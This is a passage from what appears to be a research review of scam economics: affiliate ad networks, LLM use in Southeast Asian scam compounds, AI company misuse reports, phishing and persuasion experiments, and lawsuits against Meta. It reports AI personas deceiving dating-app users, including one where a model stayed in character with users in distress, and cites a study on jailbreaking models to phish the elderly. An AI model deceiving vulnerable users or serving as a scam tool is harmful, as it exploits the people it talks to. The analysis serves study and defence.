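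A high fee is a weak sign by itself, because merchants across this market offer hundreds of dollars for a $250 deposit. Cloaking is a stronger sign, since a marketer who hides a page from reviewers presumably expects them to reject it. Whoever invented a celebrity's endorsement also knew that the ad was false. But neither proves that the marketer knew the call center would steal the deposits, and the firm that collected the fee may not have made the ad. Le Pochat and colleagues note that this division of labor lets merchants, networks and affiliates each claim ignorance of what the others do, although some people in the trade openly discuss or encourage deceptive tactics.

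Qurium also found that 10 of the 13 sponsors of a series of private parties for affiliate marketers in 2022 supplied leads to the larger operation. The application form for one party included a question about whether guests were "into Black Hat", a term for manipulative marketing. Qurium identified the operation's marketing chief as a former affiliate manager at ROI Collective, one of the suppliers. Neither he nor the company replied to Qurium's questions.

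Oray Ads did not respond to OCCRP. Affilomania, which runs the TrafficOn network, asked two people who wrote an earlier Qurium report to withdraw it to avoid a lawsuit, and Qurium refused. When Qurium presented its evidence in 2024, GetLinked's Gal Friedman said the company had no obligation to know how customers used its software, and that the social media platforms that allowed the ads were responsible. He was expressing indifference more than denying the allegations, and GetLinked can't claim to have been unaware of them after that.

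Friedman is partly right about the platforms. OCCRP names Meta, Google and Taboola, a company that places ads on other firms' websites, among the outlets for the scam ads, and all three earn money from advertising. Cloaking may have deceived their reviewers in particular cases. But unlike the platforms, the tracking service knew what the call centers paid for leads and which leads turned into deposits.

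To show that a marketer knowingly joined the fraud, prosecutors would need messages like those used to convict Epsilon's employees. The leak may contain such messages, since it includes hundreds of conversations between affiliates and the larger operation's marketing staff. The first official action concerned the other operation. In March 2025, Georgian prosecutors opened an investigation and froze the assets of key agents and managers at the call center in Tbilisi.

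## Conversational AI inside scam operations

After an ad or an affiliate delivers a lead, someone still has to talk that person into paying. Evidence on how much of this work LLMs do in real operations comes mainly from people who worked in scam compounds and from AI companies that caught scammers using their models.

### What compound workers described

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through nonprofits, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and spoke only to those who were physically safe. They took notes instead of recording the interviews.

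Two researchers then labeled passages in the notes by theme. On a subset that both had labeled, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so they understood the notes in much the same way. Kappa does not measure whether the interviewees were right, and nobody can check the notes against a recording.

The study's 87% figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Survivors sketched its floor plans, and human resources staff confirmed how many people did each job. About 260 worked on the hook and the line, the stages of outreach and trust-building. The other 40 or so handled the final extraction of money, laundering, technology and management. In their summary, Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% to scam labor in general. One division is too little evidence for that, since the researchers identified more than 500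 suspected sites in four countries, but the figure does give a sense of what share of a large operation's workers chat with targets.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty used it through software that hid their location, and managers forbade Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The 34 were not a random sample of compound workers, and people who reach researchers through the same nonprofit may have left the same compounds. If the sample had been random, the true share of users would very probably be above 90%.

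Workers mostly used ChatGPT as a writing aid. They pasted in a rough draft and asked for a version in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. When a victim wrote to them, they pasted in the messages and copied the reply it suggested. The researchers call these practices routine, a label they use when at least 75% of the 34 interviewees (26 people) described a practice.

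Other practices were only emerging, meaning that at most 11 of the 34 described them. Some operations used a model to vary their opening "wrong number" messages, some tried having one worker run several chats at once with model-written replies, and in others managers handed out libraries of prompts that had worked well. These libraries are a further hint of message testing, since the managers must have had some idea of what counted as success, but the study doesn't report how anyone measured the results.

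### Why people still do the chatting

No insider described a scam that ran without people from greeting to payment, or one that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model through its API, the interface that lets a customer's software call the model.

An example with invented numbers shows when that could be true. Suppose a worker sends 1,500 replies a day, and a model replacing the worker processes 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions and chat history for each one. At $3 per million tokens, that input alone would cost $13.50 a day. A compound that spends $10 a day on feeding, housing and guarding a worker would lose money by switching to the model. At $0.30 per million tokens, the input would cost $1.35, making the model cheaper than the worker. Smaller models already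 sold for less than that in 2024, so the insiders may have been thinking of the most capable models, or repeating what their managers had told them.

Coerced workers can also cost a compound less than their upkeep suggests, because it can take back part of their pay. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a charge for "breathing seaside air". The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026 kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, loan repayments and disciplinary fines. An operation that recovers much of what it pays its workers has less to gain from replacing them.

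Gressel and colleagues nevertheless think full automation is probably inevitable. API prices are falling, police raids make large workforces a liability, and syndicates will copy rivals who automate successfully. In their week-long experiment, an LLM agent won more trust than trained human partners, which suggests that quality won't be the obstacle.

They make an exception for the last stage, which compounds reserve for senior specialists because a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. If a victim may pay $100,000, saving a few hundred dollars in staff time is not worth the risk of losing the payment. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a similar division of labor in scams with a short, intense sales call, where one tier of scammers sometimes gains access and another handles the payout.

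### Date Bait, from the ad to the final demand

Date Bait, the fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, had automated more of the conversation than the compounds described in the interviews had. OpenAI compares Date Bait's workflow to a cold-outreach sales program.

The scammers wrote their ads with ChatGPT and targeted them using keywords that included "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Any advertiser can buy this kind of interest targeting, and OpenAI mentions no victim list or lookalike audience. The chatbot receptionist offered each man a menu of women and relationships and gave him a tracking link and promo code. These would have let the operation see where each lead came from, as the tracking service did for the Scam Empire call centers. OpenAI does not report whether anyone used the links and codes to compare ads.

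On Telegram, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside software that called OpenAI's models directly. The receptionist character became more romantic and sexual, then invited the man to join a dating platform. The platform's feed showed AI-written announcements congratulating invented customers on bonuses and prizes, like testimonials in an online shop. Once the man seemed to trust the service, the "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete paid "missions". These could include buying a VIP card, supporting a chosen woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

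The scammers also used the same ChatGPT accounts to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyze the operation's finances and track each department's performance. Daily reports listed each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value. Sales managers keep similar lists, with the expected value of each deal. However, the scammers calculated the kill values themselves, so the reports are not evidence that they used a response model.

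The sums were probably modest. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data-processing error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at exchange rates of around 16,500 rupiah to the dollar it is closer to $1,200. OpenAI also judged that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month and appeared to be taking in thousands of dollars a day. If that meant $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average loss would be $500. That is far less than a typical romance-baiting loss, which helps explain why the operation used a chatbot for its first conversations. Staffing them with people would be expensive when most targets never pay and the rest pay a few hundred dollars.

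OpenAI gives little evidence from Date Bait for its judgment that targeted ads were a key driver of engagement. It doesn't report response rates with and without the ads. Its clearest comparison comes from political influence campaigns, in which some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI calls its evidence on scams too fragmentary for reliable comparisons. Even if the ads got men to start chatting, the mentors may be the reason they paid.

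### OpenAI's other cases

Most scammers that OpenAI has caught used AI less ambitiously. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which typically asked for a translation or a piece of writing. The company concluded that scammers were fitting AI into existing schemes instead of inventing new ones. A Myanmar scam center also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, draft announcements and assign desks and dormitory beds.

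One Cambodian group staged whole conversations. It sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled a real investment firm's. People who joined soon saw half a dozen members, some confident and some hesitant, discussing their investments with an expert to guide them. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. An OpenAI investigator happened to receive one of the texts, so the company could compare what the scammers typed into ChatGPT with what their targets saw.

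A Nigerian group used ChatGPT more like a marketing consultant, asking for step-by-step advice on reaching wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads. The advice was about using an ad platform, so the platform's own tools would still have had to find the audience.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This is reassuring about how people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the product prevents more fraud than it helps commit, because one scammer's request can produce a message for thousands of people, far more than the one person a user protects by asking about a scam. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognizes, and it can easily miss those who just ask for a translation.

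In the July 2026 case, users made social media ads promising flights, meals and visas for "chatter" jobs in the Cambodian city of Poipet. Other conversations referred to apparent detention and attempted escapes. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the material, which comes from the employers' side, is consistent with what the survivors told Gressel and colleagues.

### Conversations without a human operator

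The known case closest to full automation came from a software company, not a scam compound. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help build more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

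The personas sent about 2.36 million messages over the two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. If a human worker could write 1,000 messages in a shift, the studio would have needed 170 workers every day. The average user received up to 94 messages, enough for a continuing relationship.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio recruited them as gig workers to do what the AI personas couldn't, such as appear on live video or follow a user back on social media. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies, the worker tapped one, and the studio paid the worker per message. Their main job was to make the AI personas believable, whereas workers in the compounds use AI to write faster.

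The studio defrauded users by selling them conversations with people who did not exist, and some users may never have found out. Users spent a limited allowance on matches and messages, and bought in-app coins when it ran out. The studio didn't need a specialist to persuade them to transfer their savings, which may be why it could automate so much. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence on whether software could run a whole investment scam. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income or for users' losses.

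The conversations Anthropic saw did not reveal the business behind them. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model recognized the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which the operator of a Telegram bot marketed it for romance scams. The bot offered several companies' models, and its advertising described Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with emotional intelligence. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many were active scammers or what their victims lost. The people writing to victims were the bot's customers, not Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have seen one account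 for thousands of users.

The operations differ most in who held the conversation and how the money came in.

| Operation | First contact | Building trust | Taking the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting compounds | Workers, with some model-written greetings | Workers who copy and paste ChatGPT's drafts | Senior specialists, often for tens of thousands of dollars |
| Date Bait | Paid ads and an AI receptionist | Staff and automated replies | "Mentors", probably for hundreds of dollars |
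| Dating apps | A feed of mostly AI profiles | AI personas, with people for video calls | Automatic sales of in-app coins |

Of the three cases, the one with the smallest individual payments is the most automated. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Herley's model would predict this result.

### Software sold to compounds

Some vendors sell software that removes the slow step of copying text between a chat window and ChatGPT. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. His employer, the security research nonprofit C4ADS, worked on the investigation with the Associated Press (AP). The vendors sold the tools as *chuhai* software, a Chinese term for products that help companies sell abroad.

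One tool combines accounts from 15 platforms, mostly social media, in one dashboard with automated replies and suggested follow-ups. In a 2024 job posting for an engineer to build it, the client asked for a way to see whether anyone else on the same network had already contacted a person, and to share and export leads. The tool is also advertised as tracking shifts in the emotional tone of people's replies. Another product translates chats in more than 100 languages, lets supervisors read the logs in Chinese, and includes a role-play chatbot that remembers facts about a profession so that the user can pose as someone who works in it. A third records workers' hours and captures their screens at random.

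Nearly all of these functions exist in ordinary sales software. An exporter could want a shared inbox, translation, lead records and even staff monitoring. One of the vendors apparently operated through a registered digital marketing company in Singapore, and two of its tools appeared on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. Di Girolamo suspects that the developers deliberately served scammers because of other signs, including hidden ownership, sales through Telegram, payment in cryptocurrency and related products for concealing a user's identity. The combination is hard to explain in a firm that sells mainly to exporters, although each sign has an innocent explanation on its own.

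The code analysis gives stronger evidence of what the tools could do than of what scammers did with them. C4ADS could read only part of the code, and one tool's encryption hid which models it used. The monitoring product could call more than 20 AI models or model services, but a connection in the code doesn't prove that any customer used it. That product's vendor shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers, so researchers can no longer learn more from its live sites.

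*Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an AP report carried by ABC News, recounts the experience of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift, he used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people at once.

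Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in a single month. That is nearly 1,700 people a day, many times more than he could have been courting, so most probably received little more than an opening message. The number is still large for one worker, and it comes from the operation's own files rather than an AI company's.

According to a blockchain analysis that the AP commissioned, scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. Like Chainalysis's comparison, this doesn't show that they made the money because of the tools.

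### Gaps in the evidence

AI companies see only their own customers, and they choose which cases to publish. In an earlier romance-baiting case, OpenAI described its evidence as a "specific window" and said it could not fully see how the scammers used the messages. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. A reader who counted published cases would therefore overestimate how often scammers automate whole conversations.

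The companies' information on losses is even weaker, because workers who mention takings in their messages may be exaggerating them to a supervisor or hiding some. Outside sources can confirm parts of some cases. OpenAI found another Cambodian group posing as lawyers who could recover victims' money, and the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the same scam. The warnings confirm that the scam reached the public, but not how much money it took.

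Gressel and colleagues could interview only people who had worked in a scam operation, so their method is unlikely to find one that has replaced its workers with software. Trafficking survivors also know more about their own work than about their managers' plans or budgets, which limits their evidence for the claim about labor costs. The interviews about AI ended in 2025, before the two weeks of dating-app traffic were recorded.

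The AP's work makes the evidence less dependent on any one source. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) cites tens of thousands of leaked files, interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries, and connection data from four compounds. The AP worked with C4ADS, so their findings on software are not independent, but the AP's findings agree with those of Gressel and colleagues on the central role of ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) covers the four months that Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, spent in a Myanmar compound, and he also describes ChatGPT as central.

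Together, these sources make it close to certain that the large compounds of Southeast Asia routinely use AI for writing and translation. They also support the claim that some operations are partly automated, but none describes an investment scam that runs from start to finish without people.

### Marketing tools or general assistants?

Most of the AI tools in these cases were general assistants rather than marketing products. Scammers used them for sales work, asking them to translate messages, make them warmer and suggest replies, as any sales office with foreign customers might. They borrowed from marketing mainly at the start of the funnel, where Date Bait bought ads targeted by interest and tagged its leads as any advertiser would.

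The software used in scam compounds copies the design of customer-management programs and adds an LLM. It has both legitimate and illegitimate uses, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. *Scam centres* (2026), by GI-TOC, a research group that studies organized crime, lists customer-management software among the components that would-be scammers can buy, along with scripts and databases.

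Clear cases of scammers using an LLM to decide whom to pursue are rare. The closest example is in Anthropic's 2025 report, which describes a member of a Russian-language crime forum who used Claude to sort data that malware had stolen from people's computers. The system categorized the websites each person visited, ranked them by frequency and built a profile of the person's interests, much as a marketer might. Anthropic doesn't report whether the profiles led to any successful fraud.

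This mix affects what each provider can notice. An ad platform sees the ad and where it leads, while an AI company may see only a request to translate a friendly message, which is no different from an honest request. In Date Bait, the administrative work revealed the fraud more clearly than the flirtatious messages did. The operation kept a daily list of "kill" values, which few honest businesses do, and some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

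## Experiments on personalized and automated persuasion

Records from real scams show which tools the operators used, but not how much money each tool brought in. Experiments can separate the effects of personalization, message choice and automated conversation by giving similar people different versions and comparing the results. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, so they measure milder outcomes, such as clicks, changes of opinion, trust in a chat partner or small donations to charity.

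### Personalized phishing emails

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get the reader to open a link, enter a password or pay. The first tests of AI-written phishing used models that are now several generations old. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's emails on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using research on why deception works.

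A year later the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 101 people recruited mainly around universities and randomly assigned to four groups.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| An adapted spam email | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
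| Individual emails by AI | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

For the two AI groups, software searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Full automation cost about four cents per email, while the researchers needed 34 minutes to do the same work by hand.

The tie between AI and experts is uncertain. With about 25 people per group, a 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with about 38% of those who received the other expert emails. Click rates may also be too high overall, because participants had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails based on their backgrounds, according to an earlier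 version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found lower click rates in a much larger test, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The test included 7,741 employees of a German university and was part of its regular phishing training, so staff had received a warning a week before the emails began. Open models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote personalized emails to people whose details turned up in a web search, at about three cents per email. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for each of two generic emails, one written by an LLM and one by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate.

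That comparison partly reflects differences between the recipients, because most of the generic emails went to employees who had no public information for the software to use. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the person | Personalized by LLM | Generic, by LLM | Generic, by a person |
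|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Low | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the LLM's generic email had an average click rate of about 7%, and the human-written one about 5%. Personalization therefore raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, not 3. Some of that increase may be due to the emails' different subjects rather than the personal details. One generic message was a survey invitation, and the other was a password reset much like those in earlier training.

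Personalization made almost no difference for the people with the most public information. Given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift off its subject, so the emails contained fewer details that the person would recognize. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of information, got clicks from 24% of them, so the data could evidently support much better emails than these models wrote. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the open models, so newer systems can probably close some of the gap.

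Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, later sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, equivalent to 4.5% of the emails sent. The paper calls these people "compromised", although they only opened the link. The test can't show that AI made the messages more effective because it included no human-written or generic email for comparison. The low click rate also doesn't show that older people are more careful than students, because these emails came from templates instead of individual profiles and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

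### Personality-matched ads and political chats

The best-known evidence for personalization in marketing comes from Facebook ads. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes to find people who were probably high or low in extraversion or openness to new experiences, and showed them ads written to match that trait. Matched ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

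A purchase is closer to a scammer's goal than a click. However, Dean Eckles and two other researchers pointed out in a reply that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. Its delivery system chose who in each target group saw each ad, so the audience rather than the wording may explain part of the difference.

Political experiments with random assignment found much smaller gains from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 19 LLMs discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it, and some were also trained on facts such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale of agreement, and never more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive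 as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, so personal data would add roughly 5% to its effect.

### Why the estimates of personalization differ

The difference in results is partly explained by the outcomes the experiments measured. Someone who opens an email has to decide whether it is genuine and worth their attention, and a correct detail about their work can convince them that it is. The people in the political experiments had already agreed to chat, and the model could get information about them from their replies, so a profile probably helped less.

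The comparison message matters at least as much. The 12% in Heiding's trial came from adapted spam, so the jump to 54% combines the effects of better writing, a more relevant offer and personal details. In the same trial, an email that experts sent to a whole group, changing only basic details, did as well as emails based on individual profiles. Hackenburg and colleagues compared capable models with and without personal data. This isolates the effect of personalization, which has much less room to improve on a message that a capable model has already written.

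In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the average convincingness rating by only 2.4 points out of 100, but the odds of someone saying they would click about doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Details that fitted a person's routine helped to convince them, while wrong or vague details aroused suspicion.

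Those participants knew the emails were fake, so they were predicting their own behavior. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study, reached a similar result. Among 35 AI-written emails, the more personalized ones were rated as less suspicious. This study also did not test whether people would trust a real message.

All these studies concern what to say to a person, not whom to approach. Epsilon used response models to find people who were likely to pay, who then all got much the same letter. Experiments that assign messages at random deliberately remove that kind of selection, so the small gain in political chats is not evidence that a list of past victims would be of little use to a scammer.

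### Choosing the message

In the 2025 political experiments, the choice of message mattered about five times as much as personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models either one of eight strategies or a basic instruction to persuade. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction. A chat was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would not deter a scammer.

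In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI chats to ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with an unrelated chat, these raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it got the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second study. Across models and strategies, the effect on opinion was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing.

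A scam team that kept the script that drew the friendliest replies could therefore miss the most effective one. Finding the most effective script might also bring only modest gains, because all eight strategies increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The researchers suggest that getting people into the conversation at all may be harder. OpenAI reached a similar view of Date Bait.

### A week of chat with a human and an LLM

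The experiment closest to a romance-baiting scam is the one that Gressel and colleagues ran alongside their interviews with people from scam compounds. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its wider network, used four in a pilot and enrolled the other 32. Ten withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries.

Each of the 22 participants chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, believing both were human. One was a person from the university who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. The other was an LLM agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, with software that imitated the timing and small mistakes of human texting. Both partners followed a week-long plan, based on scammers' manuals, to build platonic trust. The researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with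 each partner.

At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on standard questionnaires. The LLM scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings was not statistically significant.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% installed the LLM's app and 18% the human's, or roughly 10 people and 4. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value, which would depend on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives 0.07, and if none did, 0.18. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity app.

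The ten withdrawals add some doubt, although the researchers attribute them to a lack of time or interest. Everyone had both kinds of partner, so the withdrawals could not have made one group more trusting than the other. But if all ten would have refused both requests, the rates among the original 32 would be about 31% and 13%. The sample also came from a university network, where people may be more used to digital communication than a typical target. Gressel and colleagues argue that the threat to others is therefore greater, but the experiment can't confirm this.

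The human partners were a weak benchmark. They had two days of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and face punishment for missing a quota. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Participants also typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM, so its advantage may have come more from constant attention than from skill in manipulation, though either would help an operation build trust.

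Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided that the LLM was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people noticed the signs but had no reason to act on them.

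The app request represented the point when a scammer asks a victim to install a fake investment platform. Installing a free app takes a minute, and the person can delete it. In a real scam, the victim would still have to deposit money. The 46% therefore measures cooperation, not how many people would pay.

### AI against professional fundraisers

Later work tested newer models against more skilled human persuaders and measured real donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted by text about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a canvasser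 gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

In the same project, AI also changed opinions more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had spent hours practicing against it. The AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at telling which partners had made things up.

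This limit is relevant to romance-baiting scams because an instant 300-word reply would give away a machine posing as a person. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters and about twice as persuasive as ordinary crowd workers. This may explain why Gressel's agent could beat lightly trained humans while writing short, delayed messages. But the researchers did not repeat the speed test with donations, so it isn't clear what produced the AI's lead there.

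### What carries over to losing money

The cost estimates apply most directly to fraud, since a scammer pays the same few cents for a personalized email as a researcher does. The evidence that an LLM can keep up a text relationship for a week without being discovered also applies fairly well, although a romance-baiting scam can last for months. It is much harder to infer the size of any effect on income from these experiments.

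The phishing experiments measured clicks but not payments, so Heiding's team needed an outside figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment in order to estimate profits. They found no credible figure for fraud and used one from ordinary online marketing, where conversion rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry, with a median of 2.35%. They also assumed that a victim loses $136, that labor costs $2.25 an hour in a low-wage setting and that the software costs about $16,000 to develop.

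With the study's 54% click rate and the median conversion rate, the attacker breaks even after emailing about 9,900 people. With the 10% click rate from the German university, the break-even point rises to about 69,000. If the conversion rate were also the lowest one, the attacker would lose a little money on every email and never recover the development cost. The model also leaves out the labor of turning a click into a payment, which is most of the work in a romance-baiting scam. Claims that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable therefore depend heavily on a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

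Findings about opinions apply least well to fraud. The petition experiments show that a method's effect on what people think does not reliably predict its effect on what they do. The opinion changes also mostly faded. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Fading matters less to a scammer, who can keep the conversation going and needs the belief to last only until the victim pays.

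Participants in these studies were also paid to read and reply, while someone who gets an unexpected message from a scammer can ignore it. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a result that would fit this concern. Success in a paid chat is better evidence about people who have already answered a scammer than about everyone the scammer contacts.

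Higher trust should help a compound's specialists when they take over contact with a victim. But no experiment has measured how much more money people lose when their trust scores rise, so the 46% and 18% figures can't be used to predict that automated scams would earn two and a half times as much.

The donation result comes closest to fraud because people gave up real money after a single chat. But the money was part of a small windfall, and it went to a charity they had heard of. A person about to transfer $20,000 in savings has more reason to hesitate, search for warnings or ask a relative. The AI's lead over human fundraisers is therefore more likely to apply to small payments, such as buying coins in a fake dating app, than to the largest investment losses.

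Average effects may also obscure effects on the people who matter most to a scammer. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. People who have answered an ad for a trading system may similarly be easier to persuade than a random sample. But payers can be so rare that an ordinary experiment would include very few of them. If a better script raised the share of people who pay from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 12,000 people per version for the difference to equal two standard errors.

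## Civil suits over platforms' part in scam ads

An automated ad platform may not have emails like those that helped convict Epsilon's employees. Victims and government lawyers in the United States have instead brought civil suits against Meta, and these require less proof than a criminal case. Most of the suits must first overcome a defense under a federal law known as Section 230.

### What Section 230 protects

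Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbor, the neighbor can sue him but not the website. Websites get the same protection for paid ads. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, courts have widely applied the law to fraudulent ads since a 2009 case against Google.

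The protection does not cover content that the platform itself provides. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as one of its providers, so a single ad can have two. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Picking the typeface for a fake investment ad does not meet that test, but adding a promise of 10% a week probably does. The suits against Meta concern the wide range of conduct between these two examples, where a platform varies an ad, tests it or decides who sees it.

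Section 230 also doesn't excuse a company from its own promises. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of a suit by Facebook users who had lost money to scam ads. It held that Meta could owe them a contractual duty if its terms of service showed that it intended to be bound to take "appropriate action" against such ads (Stieber, 2024). The court threw out the users' other claims, including negligence. The contract dispute has since returned to the Ninth Circuit, where Meta argues that the phrase is only a warning that it may remove users' posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). If the users win, platforms could reduce their legal risk by promising less in their terms of service.

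### One judge, two results

The forerunner of the recent cases was a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose image scammers had used in cryptocurrency ads. In 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss it because Meta's role in optimizing and generating the ads raised factual questions that he could not resolve under Section 230. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

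Two later cases are useful to compare because they involve the same kind of scam and Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on both on March 24, 2026. In each, scammers allegedly used Meta's platforms to draw people into chat groups and persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock. The organizers could then sell their own shares at the inflated price.

| Case | Who sued | Meta's alleged part | First ruling on Section 230 | What followed |
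|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest | A businessman whose image scammers used | Optimizing and generating ads | Did not end the case | Discovery |
| Bouck | Investors who bought the stock | Writing text and making images with AI | Did not end the case | Dismissal under securities law |
| Suddeth | Two financial advisers whose images scammers used | Amplifying the ads | Ended the original complaint | A narrower complaint |

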